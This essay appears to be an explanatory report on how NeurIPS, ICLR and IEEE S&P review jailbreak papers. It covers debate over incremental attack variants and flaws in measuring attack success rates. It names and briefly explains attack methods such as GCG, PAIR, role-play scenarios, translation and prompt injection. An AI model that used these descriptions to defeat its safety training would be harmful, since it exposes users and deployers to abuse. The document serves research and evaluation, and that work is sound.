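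The conferences also differ on what counts as already known, which matters in a field where most results first appear as preprints. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS treats work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous, so reviewers should generally not reject a submission based on comparison with it. Anything earlier is prior work, even if it has not been peer reviewed. ICLR does not require authors to compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints. Reviewers can therefore more easily reject an attack variant as unoriginal at NeurIPS than at ICLR if it closely resembles an unpublished preprint from the previous year.

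### IEEE S&P and an accepted jailbreak SoK

IEEE S&P's *Call for Papers* (2025) for its 2026 symposium invites "novel research contributions", which may include empirical evaluation and measurement. Its list of topics uses the word "novel" only for attacks, in "Attacks with novel insights, techniques, or results" and "Novel attacks on ML systems", and not for defensive topics such as methods for protecting the integrity of machine-learning systems. This may be meant to encourage attack papers, or to warn that an attack has to be new to be worth submitting. S&P says the list is not exhaustive, so the difference in wording is probably not very significant.

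Systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers have their own criteria. A suitable SoK offers an important new viewpoint on an established area, a convincing and comprehensive new taxonomy, or compelling evidence that supports or challenges a long-held belief. Because supporting evidence counts, a systematic re-examination of many attacks could qualify even if it upheld a common belief about them, though a paper confirming one old attack would be too narrow.

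S&P accepted a jailbreak paper of this type for 2026. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 34 published attacks into seven types and defenses by the stage at which they act, such as before or after the model responds. They proposed 14 measures for attacks, defenses and judges, and used them to test 13 known attacks and 5 known defenses in more than 48,000 attempts.

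The published meta-review records the paper's scientific contribution as "Provides a Valuable Step Forward in an Established Field". The committee gave three reasons for acceptance, none of which depends on a new attack or defense: the paper systematizes attacks and defenses, its framework improves how people assess them, and its evaluation gives later researchers a reference point.

The case is weaker evidence for taxonomies alone, because two of the three reasons concern evaluation. Xu and colleagues also ran experiments that answered new questions. One tested whether newer models resist jailbreaks only because their training data included HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests. When they trained two older models on HarmBench, the average attack success rate on those models fell, but only to 32.1%, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models. Exposure to the test could explain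 part of the improvement, but apparently not all of it. NeurIPS and ICML also say they value this kind of insight from existing methods.

The meta-review lists no concerns about the paper, but the reviewers may have had some, because IEEE S&P lets authors revise an accepted paper and removes concerns that the revision resolves. A single acceptance also doesn't show how many other SoKs the committee rejected.

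### Four invented submissions at NeurIPS

Four imaginary papers help to show where the NeurIPS criteria protect an author and where they leave room for rejection.

Suppose a researcher creates an attack variant by putting harmful requests into a new fictional scenario, which raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 62% to 67% on 200 test requests. The paper belongs in the General category. One of the questions about significance is whether a paper performs a task better than earlier work, and this one does. Its originality is more doubtful. The researcher would have to explain what the new scenario reveals, for instance that safety training misses a whole class of requests, and why earlier papers had not already shown it.

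The evidence for an improvement is also weak. A five-point gain on 200 requests is ten more successes. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points worse to 14 points better. A reviewer could reasonably lower the paper's quality rating for claiming an improvement. If the researcher splits the work into several similar papers, one per scenario, NeurIPS may reject them all for "thin slicing".

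Suppose another team repeats a 2023 attack on the original models with a more careful judge and gets roughly the original attack success rate. The paper doesn't fit the Negative Results type, because the attack worked as expected. It could go to General as an evaluation of an existing method, or to the separate track, which explicitly lists replication studies.

In the separate track, NeurIPS says such a paper can be significant if it gives meaningful insight into the "robustness or limitations" of existing evaluations, and a successful replication is evidence of robustness. But the guidance on originality mentions new insights, exposing failure modes, and demonstrating the limits of established practice. A replication that confirms every result exposes no failure and finds no limit, so it has to rely on new insight. In the main track, a hostile reviewer could call the results well known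 and give the paper a 1. This submission seems the most vulnerable of the four, even though people who rely on the original result would benefit from knowing that it holds. The team could strengthen the paper by testing more models or showing that the choice of judge mattered less than researchers had assumed.

If a published safeguard reportedly cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 5%, and a researcher's adaptive attack raises it back to 55%, a paper that explains the failure well could go to Negative Results or General. It could also go to the separate track if its main finding is that the original authors tested their defense badly.

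Under Negative Results, the author has to show that people believed in the defense. A reviewer can call the result insignificant if nobody uses the defense, or unsurprising if most researchers expected it to fail. But a reviewer should not demand a repaired version, because NeurIPS explicitly allows a negative-results paper to leave the remedy to later work.

In a severity study, subject experts rate how much the answers produced by several jailbreaks would help someone without specialist training. They find that the attack with the highest attack success rate gives some of the least useful answers. The study could be Use-Inspired if it meets an existing need outside the NeurIPS community, such as a security team's need to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Reviewers of Use-Inspired papers also expect insights that guide the development of methods, so a ranking of attacks by danger might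 not be enough.

The separate track seems a better fit. A measure of severity that changes the ranking of attacks is almost exactly what NeurIPS describes as a significant contribution to metrics, and it does not have to outperform anything. The practical requirements are harder to meet. If the authors submit it as a human-centered evaluation, they need ethics-board approval or an equivalent and must confirm that participants were paid fairly. If they submit the rated answers as a dataset, reviewers must be able to see them. NeurIPS allows restricted access in rare cases for ethical reasons, but only through an established and efficient process for vetting who gets access.

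### Whether reviewers follow the criteria

Conference organizers do not seem confident that reviewers will apply these rules fairly. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", and asks them to check whether reviewers adapt their reviews to each paper's type of contribution. ACL Rolling Review compiled its list of doubtful objections from problems at past conferences. Since October 2024, it has let authors report a reviewer who calls a paper "not novel" without citing earlier work, and the area chair decides whether the complaint has merit.

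Unsupported complaints about novelty appear to be fairly common among poor review comments. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) reproduce a chart from LazyReview, a dataset of review comments labeled by the kind of lazy thinking they show. "Not Enough Novelty" is one of the most frequent labels, only slightly less frequent than the most common one. However, the dataset covers language-technology papers in general, and we can't tell from a count of lazy comments what share of all novelty judgments are wrong.

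Contribution types are only useful if people agree on what they mean. In *Towards Reliable Paper Contributions Annotation in the ACL Rolling Review*, Aubert-Béduchaud, Boudin and colleagues (2026) had domain experts relabel papers and found substantial disagreement with the authors' own labels, which they blame on a lack of clear definitions. NeurIPS gives longer definitions, which may help, but reviewers cannot change a type they think is wrong and may judge the paper by the wrong standard.

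There is less research on security venues. *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (2022), a study of peer review in computer security, notes that nobody had previously investigated how reviewers judge security research in practice. In *CFP Changes for the 2024 Conference*, IEEE S&P's organizers complain that reviewers kept demanding more than the organizers considered necessary for an acceptable paper. At that point in the 2023 cycle, about 1.5% of papers had been accepted outright and another 5% on condition of revisions. The organizers introduced public meta-reviews, hoping reviewers would tolerate flaws more readily if their criticisms were published. They also told reviewers not to review papers they had already rejected elsewhere, partly to stop people from blocking competitors.

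*Reviewing at S&P 2026*, by a committee member who writes as mohannadcse (2026), reports that S&P accepted 253 of 1,995 submissions (12.7%) for 2026. Comparing this rate with 2023's does not prove that public meta-reviews worked, because the 2023 figures leave out papers that S&P accepted after major revisions.

mohannadcse reviewed 20 of the submissions, of which S&P accepted two. Many of the rejected papers had found real and previously unknown vulnerabilities. In nearly every case the problem, in this reviewer's view, was that the authors had no clear research question, gave a vague account of the attacker, or did not justify their methods. One of the two accepted papers had some of the same weaknesses, but its vulnerabilities were so serious that the committee took it anyway. This suggests that a new attack is not enough by itself at S&P and that severity can sometimes make up for weak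 framing. It is one person's account, though, and the papers were about security vulnerabilities in general rather than jailbreaks.

The large number of submissions probably makes it harder for reviewers to follow detailed guidance. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and describes its situation as a "reviewing crisis". A hurried reviewer can write "limited novelty" in seconds, but judging whether a replication offers real insight requires closely reading both the new paper and the original.

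None of this evidence separates new attacks from replications, defense tests or severity studies. NeurIPS introduced its contribution types only this year, so its reviewers judged earlier jailbreak papers without them. Once NeurIPS publishes its reviews of accepted 2026 papers, researchers could check whether reviewers who mention novelty apply the standard for the paper's type. That check would miss most rejected papers, because NeurIPS publishes their reviews only if the authors agree.

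## Are small variations on known attacks rewarded?

Reviewers who follow the published criteria could reasonably accept or reject a variant of a known attack that raises the attack success rate (ASR) by a few points. Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, complains that such variants keep appearing as preprints and at conferences, and urges researchers not to write new ones without a very good reason. ICLR itself published the complaint in its Blogposts series.

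### Rando's argument

Rando starts from the usual view that a jailbreak tests a model's safeguards. On that view, a new jailbreak is worth publishing if people can learn something from it about how safeguards fail.

The earliest jailbreaks mattered because they showed that a model might answer a forbidden request if the user changed the input. Some later methods mattered too. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a request. Surprisingly, strings found on one model often worked on others. PAIR and similar methods have one LLM write jailbreaks for another. Rando thinks these methods mattered because they were fundamentally new ways to attack models at scale.

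Since then, in Rando's view, jailbreaking has become a contest like ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for years to raise accuracy. In a typical paper, researchers slightly change an attack that already works on certain models and report a 5% gain on the same models. The most common example is a new fictional scenario for a role-play attack. The scenario may work better, but researchers already knew that role-play works.

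Rando argues that these gains matter little, since researchers still test robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. GCG appears in 376 of the 932 papers audited in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, more than any other attack, and all four of the audited benchmarks that test for harmful text include it.

Researchers may keep using GCG because everyone else does, which makes results easy to compare, so its popularity doesn't prove that newer attacks are useless. GCG can also be a poor test of robustness. R2D2, a model released with the HarmBench benchmark, was trained specifically against GCG. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, accepted at ICLR 2025, reports a 100% ASR against R2D2, with GPT-4 as the judge. Anyone who tested R2D2 only with GCG could have badly overestimated its robustness.

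A variant can also be useful without revealing a new weakness. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) found GCG inefficient and set out to improve it in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. If jailbreaks are evaluation tools, a faster one lets developers run more tests for the same money. That seems a benefit, though perhaps more an engineering contribution than a scientific one.

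### Rando's criteria for a main-conference paper

Rando gives three criteria for a jailbreak paper at a main conference:

- It should uncover a weakness in a model or defense that somebody claims is robust. The target should have training against jailbreaks, and the test requests should violate the policy that determines what it refuses. One example would be a systematic way past Circuit Breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content.
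- It should not iterate on a known weakness. This rules out another fictional scenario or encoding. It also rules out a small change that gets an attack past a patch, since researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.
- It should explore new threat models (assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do) in new kinds of system, such as agents or models that accept images.

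A paper presumably does not have to do all of this. For example, an attack on a new kind of agent may have no supposedly robust defense to beat.

The rule against iteration is the hardest to apply, because it depends on how broadly a reviewer describes the known weakness. Nearly every jailbreak since 2023 is an iteration if the weakness is that safety training fails on unusual inputs, but hardly any are if it is that models answer requests in one particular code. *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) disguises a harmful request by rearranging its text, which looks like another encoding. But the researchers chose this method after finding that models struggle with text when its beginning is disturbed, which is a more general claim about how models process text. ICML accepted the paper, though a reviewer could also have defended rejecting it.

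One study suggests that Rando is right about how much attacks overlap. According to Papernotes' *LLM Safety*, a collection of paper summaries, researchers extracted about 17,000 techniques from 32 attack papers and compressed them into about 400 basic ones. They could then describe attacks from outside those papers as combinations of a few old techniques. Models trained on such combinations gave fewer harmful responses to unfamiliar jailbreaks than models trained in other ways, without refusing too many ordinary requests.

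If that result holds up, it supports both sides. Most new attacks would be recombinations, as Rando suspects, but a large collection of them would also be useful for training a defense. The researchers could not have built their collection from two or three landmark papers.

Rando's criteria favor papers that break published defenses, but they would do little for some of the other work that reviewers may neglect. Replicating GCG with a better judge uncovers no new weakness, and neither does studying how dangerous jailbroken answers are. Reviewers who applied the criteria to every jailbreak paper would reject more variants, but they would also have grounds to reject replications and severity studies.

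### The comparison with buffer overflows

Rando recommends research on buffer overflows as a model. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess overwrites neighboring memory, which may let an attacker take control of the program. "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a 1996 tutorial, made this kind of attack widely known.

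According to Rando, academics did not respond to buffer overflows with hundreds of papers on yet another overflow attack. Some of the influential work exploited overflows in fundamentally new ways, such as return-into-libc, which reuses code already in memory instead of adding the attacker's own. The rest produced defenses such as stack canaries, marker values that reveal when something has overwritten the memory around them.

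The comparison is only partly convincing. Rando gives no count of overflow papers, and much of this history took place outside academic conferences. "Smashing the Stack" came out in Phrack, a hacker magazine, and return-into-libc first appeared on a security mailing list in 1997. There were plenty of minor variations, but people who found them could report them to the vendor or post them to a list. Jailbreak variants may crowd conferences partly because researchers lack an equally established outlet.

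Memory errors are also easier to analyze than jailbreaks. Researchers agree on what an overflow is, and a stack canary blocks a specific step in the attack. Nobody can explain as precisely why refusal training fails, so it is harder to predict which variations will be informative.

Even in software security, it could be hard to tell a small variation from a major advance. Hovav Shacham's 2007 ACM CCS paper introduced return-oriented programming, which became one of the main ways of exploiting memory errors and prompted years of research on defenses. Yet its title described the work as return-into-libc "without function calls", which sounds like a variation on a ten-year-old attack.

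### Objections and Rando's answers

Rando later added a section to the post with objections from colleagues. One is that authors are poor judges of their own impact, since most believe that theirs is the jailbreak paper worth writing, so reviewers have to help decide. Rando calls this a great point but still thinks that such posts encourage people to reflect, and suggests discussing a project with colleagues and outside reviewers while it is still an idea.

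This is sensible advice, because an early conversation with a colleague can save months of work. But it probably has limited influence on an author who expects a conference to publish the variant, since the colleague can only advise.

Another objection is that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see those people work on problems where they might make more of a difference. The disagreement is mostly about what these people would otherwise do. A new PhD student might finish a role-play variant in a few months and learn a lot about running experiments, but might get nowhere on a harder problem. This is a good argument for doing such projects, but a weaker one for accepting them at ICLR, since a student can learn just as much from a paper at a workshop.

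Rando's colleagues also suggested that the field might be making progress, since deployed systems are getting harder to jailbreak. Rando agrees that they are, but attributes most of the improvement to closed systems with many components. Outsiders cannot easily examine these systems, and Rando says they make it harder to tell whether scientific understanding is improving. Worst-case robustness, meaning resistance to the best possible attack, remains unsolved, and people have broken every available system in some way.

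Later evidence fits both views. Xu and colleagues found in their IEEE S&P paper that the best newer models resisted known attacks better than older ones. But tests with known attacks provide little evidence about the worst case. Testing variants of a failed attack can show whether a model has become generally more robust or has only learned to recognize the old version. Rando argues that researchers already know the answer, because patches do not fix underlying weaknesses. That assumption has been safe so far, but it needs to be rechecked as defenses change.

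### Zhang's claim that novelty is cheaper for attacks

Rando mainly addresses researchers' choices, while Zhang puts more of the blame on how the field recognizes novelty. Attack researchers can claim a contribution by finding a new kind of attack, trying an old technique on a new target, or showing that a system fails under conditions nobody had tested. Every new model or interface adds another target. One new failure is often enough for an attack paper, whereas a defense paper has to show that the defense still works after attackers adapt.

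Suppose a company adds voice input to its chatbot. One team reads known jailbreaks aloud and finds that several still work. Another team builds a filter for spoken jailbreaks. The first team can write up a few clear successes, while the second has to test its filter on different accents and languages, on harmless requests it might block, and against attackers who know how it works.

Zhang's reasoning is plausible, but the evidence does not concern jailbreaks. The main example is a surge of membership inference papers, many with weak evaluations, after the release of the GPT models. Zhang does not compare the novelty scores that reviewers gave to attacks and defenses. By Zhang's own count, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS published slightly more defenses than attacks, which would be surprising if they held attacks to a much lower standard.

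Zhang and Rando also see new targets differently. Zhang thinks they make novelty too easy to claim, while Rando considers them a good reason to publish. Both can be right, depending on what the attack reveals. Reading an old jailbreak into a microphone mostly confirms what people would expect, while an attack through an agent's stored memory exploits something a plain chatbot doesn't have. Both targets were new when they were first attacked, so a reviewer who asks only whether the target is new will treat the two papers alike.

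Zhang accepts that some areas need many attack papers while researchers are still working out how systems fail, but argues that once the main threats are well known, another attack is worth less than a better defense. Research on text jailbreaks of chatbots is probably well past that point, but research on attacks against agents probably isn't.

### The audit of 932 papers

*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit from May 2026, gives the broadest picture of which attacks researchers write about. Four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack from preprints from 2023 to 2026. They considered only attacks on a model in use, not on its training. After setting aside 69 papers with no such attacks, they had 863 papers with 6,366 mentions, and they merged these mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks. The table covers the attacks they could classify.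 A paper can count toward several rows because most papers mention several attacks.

| Type | Papers | Distinct attacks | Presented as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | 1,350 | 628 |
| Methods for generating attacks, such as GCG and PAIR | 606 | 492 | 270 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads) | 192 | 267 | 148 |
| Information disclosure | 55 | 84 | 40 |
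| Service disruption (making a model slow, costly or less useful) | 49 | 103 | 46 |
| Interfering with how the model generates text | 44 | 62 | 34 |

More than four in five of the 863 papers mention a jailbreak, though the focus on jailbreaks has eased a little. Attacks meant to bypass safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

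The audit also shows that many attacks closely resemble each other. The auditors sorted the attacks into 507 narrow types, 60 of which contain ten or more distinct attacks. The type for GCG contains 67 attacks, including 27 that researchers had presented as new. The type for attacks in which an LLM repeatedly refines a prompt contains 57, including 40 presented as new. These clusters are the audit's best evidence that researchers write many variants. However, the auditors consider some types too broad and recommend splitting them, so some attacks of the same type may differ in important ways.

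The auditors' figure for novelty is less helpful. They report that the share of new attacks has settled at around 18%, and conclude that about a fifth of newly reported attacks genuinely extend their classification. But they told Gemini to mark an attack as new whenever a paper presented it as its own contribution, so another fictional scenario would count. The 18% is also a share of all mentions, including old attacks that papers cite or use for comparison. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four old ones has a share of 20%, whether its own attack is a breakthrough or a trivial change.

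The number of new attacks per paper is more informative. It has been between 1.2 and 1.6 in every half-year since mid-2023. It was 1.3 in the first half of 2025, when Rando's post came out, and has been about 1.4 since. Researchers evidently did not stop presenting new attacks, though we cannot tell from the audit how many Rando would have considered worthwhile.

A similar problem affects the auditors' claim that work on generating attacks has moved from discovery to refinement. They base it on the fact that new attacks make up only 11% of the attack mentions in that category, compared with 22% for jailbreaking. But new attacks make up about 55% of the distinct attacks in the category, as high a share as in any other. The 11% probably reflects how often authors mention GCG, PAIR and a few other famous methods.

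The auditors then checked which attacks the public benchmarks test, using a grid of four attacker goals and six kinds of technique. HarmBench covers four of the 24 combinations, all of them attempts to get harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks for agents, cover the same two combinations, which involve prompt injection. (These two overlap by the auditors' own classification, although the auditors say that the three benchmarks do not.) AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new combinations, so 18 have no standard test.

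Existing benchmarks could encourage small variations on known attacks, whatever reviewers think of them. A researcher with a new role-play attack can run it on HarmBench and compare its results with those of earlier attacks, while a researcher studying a neglected kind of attack may first have to invent a way to measure it. For example, one attack makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much text while their answers remain correct. It isn't a jailbreak, and a benchmark that looks only for harmful content would miss it.

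The papers come from an attack-focused database run by Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing LLM applications and publishes no criteria for including papers. The auditors compared the database with an independent survey and found that it contained only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers, though their classification did include the techniques from the other 18. The audit is therefore better evidence of the range of known techniques than of how many papers exist on each. It also covers preprints whether or not a conference accepted them, so it cannot show which ones reviewers rewarded.

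### Variants that conferences accepted

Reviewers do accept some papers of the kind Rando criticizes. ICLR 2025 accepted Jia and colleagues' improvements to GCG. It also accepted *Functional Homotopy* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack that solves a series of progressively harder search problems and succeeds 20–30% more often than earlier methods against models such as Llama-2 and Llama-3. The mathematical approach may well be new to jailbreaking, but researchers already knew that automated search could defeat these models, so the paper looks more like a better attack on a known weakness than the discovery of a new one.

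ICLR was still accepting refinements a year after Rando's post. One accepted for 2026, *Align to Misalign*, builds on earlier methods in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak prompt. Those methods often use only whether an attempt succeeded as feedback, or depend on a human-written scoring guide. The new method improves the scoring guide along with the prompts. A reviewer could call this incremental or value it for addressing a real problem with automated judges.

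*Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Panda and colleagues, argues that many known vulnerabilities have a common cause. Safety training can mainly change the first few words of a model's response, so an attacker who gets the model past those words may face little further resistance. The paper was one of the best received at ICLR 2025. Reviewers gave it scores of 10, 8, 10 and 10, and the conference chose it for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive.

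Reviewers can be very enthusiastic about a paper that explains existing attacks instead of adding another. But Qi and colleagues needed a varied set of known attacks to find what they had in common, and some of those attacks may have looked like minor variations when they were published.

These cases are examples of papers ICLR accepted, but they don't show how many similar papers it rejected. Acceptance also doesn't show that reviewers liked the variation itself, since they may have thought the novelty modest and accepted the paper for its thorough experiments.

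ICLR's public reviews can show whether reviewers objected to an attack's similarity to earlier ones and whether the area chair accepted the paper anyway. ICLR reset the 2026 scores after the leak, so they don't show whether authors persuaded reviewers to drop an objection.

### Variants may be common because they are cheap

Variants could be common even if reviewers dislike them. Suppose a researcher can finish an attack variant in two months, and reviewers accept 15% of such papers. A more ambitious project takes eight months, and reviewers accept 35% of those. In a year, the researcher could write six variants and expect 0.9 acceptances, or complete one and a half ambitious projects and expect about 0.5. Authors can also send rejected papers to another conference, which helps researchers who write more papers.

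The numbers are invented, but variants probably do take little work to produce. If most attacks recombine a few hundred known techniques, a researcher can produce another without a fundamental insight. Methods such as PAIR also automate much of the trial and error. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and research repositories that together list more than 200 attacks.

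Reviewers may also accept some variants without recognizing them as variants, because so many attacks are in circulation. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found GCG under 29 different names. It also examined 76 doubtful claims of novelty and found five cases in which researchers had rediscovered an existing attack without crediting it. That is a small number, but the checks could catch a false claim only if another paper in the collection contradicted it. A reviewer with four papers to assess will often have less material to check a claim against.

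The remedy depends on whether variants are common because reviewers like them or because they take little work. Asking reviewers to be stricter about novelty might help less than hoped. In the example above, they would have to cut the acceptance rate for variants from 15% to below 9% before the ambitious project became the better choice. A limit on submissions would work more directly. If the researcher could submit only one paper a year, the ambitious project would be the better choice without any change in reviewing, since it has a 35% chance of acceptance, compared with 15% for a variant.

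## Do reported success rates show how much harm an attack could do?

Researchers who propose attack variants usually support them with a higher attack success rate (ASR). This figure is a poor guide to severity. It can rise because a researcher allowed more attempts, chose easier requests or used a more lenient judge, and even an accurate ASR counts an insulting poem the same as a working weapon design.

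### How attempts add up

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on n harmful requests, with up to K attempts at each. The judge labels every response a success or a failure. Let S₁ be 1 if the judge accepts at least one response to the first request and 0 if it accepts none, and so on up to Sₙ. A common definition is then:

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

The ASR is therefore a share of requests, not of attempts. If the researcher makes 20 attempts at each of 50 requests, and the judge accepts one response to each of 25 requests and none to the other 25, the ASR is 50%, even though only 25 of the 1,000 responses (2.5%) succeeded.

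If every attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 60% for 90. The attack is the same in each case. Counting repeated attempts can still make sense, since a real attacker can also try again, but a 60% rate from 90 attempts doesn't show that an attack is better than another that scored 20% with one attempt.

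A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses, 90 attempts would produce an ASR of about 60% against a model that never gave a harmful answer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking responses by hand, particularly for attacks that make many attempts.

### Eight attacks under three judges

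Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much these choices can matter. They ran eight known attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. They used three judges: a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and an LLM. The LLM, Qwen3-30B, followed scoring instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark and checked whether each answer was specific and convincing.

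The table shows average ASRs across the three models for four of the attacks and for all eight together.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (an LLM rewrites the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
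| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and last under the LLM judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives an attacker nothing useful.

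The gap between judges depends on the attack. The classifier produced a much higher ASR for translation than the LLM judge did, but a much lower one for DeepInception, where it counted no successes. A reader can't convert one judge's ASRs into another's by subtracting a fixed amount.

The ranking of two attacks also reversed when the number of attempts changed. On Vicuna, with the LLM judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% and DeepInception scored 32%. But the rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one attempt. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. They also cut rewriting from five searches to one, which changes the prompts it explores, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

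The simple formula overestimates DeepInception's ASR. If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt, five attempts should have produced an ASR of about 85%, but the observed ASR was 66%. This suggests that some requests were much harder than others, since repeating an attempt helps little when its chance of success is close to zero.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the original requests without any attack. With one attempt per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 attempts per request, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the LLM judge. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Researchers can credit an attack that makes 100 attempts per request only if it succeeds more often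 than 100 attempts with the original request.

The study's three models are small, and two of them date from 2023, so the results may not apply to current systems. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and claim no statistical significance. They also did not validate the LLM judge against human labels in this setting, so 2.7% may not be the true rate for translation. The same LLM helped run two of the attacks, PAIR and persuasive prompts, which may have biased its scores. These problems make the exact rankings doubtful, but they can hardly explain a gap of 93 percentage points, especially when so many of the accepted responses were plainly useless.

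### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical example, in which the two-year survival rate of patients on a new drug is higher than the three-year survival rate of patients on an old one. That difference would not show that the new drug is better.

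One published jailbreak paper compared two attacks after giving them very different numbers of attempts. It reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, and 31% for GCG, the search-based attack from 2023. GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392. Even a 1% chance of success per response would give a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

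Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on Llama 2. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, while the ASR for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. A hypothetical example with two requests shows how both can happen. Under one setting, the model answers the first request 40% of the time and never answers the second. Under a more random setting, it answers each 20% of the time. The average for a single response is 20% in both cases. But after 49 attempts at each request, the ASR is about 50% under the first setting and nearly 100% under the second.

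Repeating an unmodified request can also work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 160 unmodified requests, sampled 50 responses to each at a highly random setting, and obtained an ASR of 83%. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had used the same requests and about 50 attempts, and its best attack scored 88%. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point difference may not mean much. But most of the other attacks in that comparison scored below 60% on Llama 2, which suggests that they should have been tested against plain repetition.

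Those 160 requests also failed the second condition. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. Readers learn little about a model's safeguards from a high ASR on harmless questions.

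Errors by the judge can make two equally safe models look different. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge accepts a share T of real successes and a share F of failures, then on average:

reported ASR = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true attack success rate (ASR) is 50% for both models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the reported ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures from one model, but 90% of successes and 30% of failures from the other. Anyone who knows the share of successes the judge accepts (T) and the share of failures it accepts (F) can recover the true rate as (reported ASR − F) / (T − F). Researchers rarely report these shares for each model or attack, so readers usually can't make the correction.

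However, Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming doesn't always need a measurement, since a single example can prove that a weakness exists. A rough ASR might therefore be enough for a paper that reveals a new kind of weakness, but a paper whose main claim is that its variant of an attack raises ASR by five percentage points needs a more careful measurement.

### How noisy the measurements are

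A gain of that size is often too small to detect. Jailbreak test sets typically contain 100 to 500 requests, and some researchers use only 40 or 50 of them. As Beyer and colleagues point out, if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The interval doesn't account for any difference between the test requests and what real attackers ask.

Small technical choices can affect the ASR as much as the attack does. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose, varying details such as the conversation format and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. Two papers could easily differ on these points without mentioning them.

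Better judges have reduced some errors but introduced others. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) traces a shift from checking for refusal phrases to using classifiers for toxic content, and then to using LLMs and classifiers trained to recognize jailbreaks. Toxicity classifiers were a poor test of success because they can flag offensive responses that don't answer the question and miss dangerous answers that are polite.

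LLM judges vary widely too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. Three LLM judges were usually right when they reported a success, but they found only 6% to 65% of the real ones. A classifier trained for the task found 97%, although about one in six of the successes it reported was false. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that their ASRs differed by up to 25% for particular attacks.

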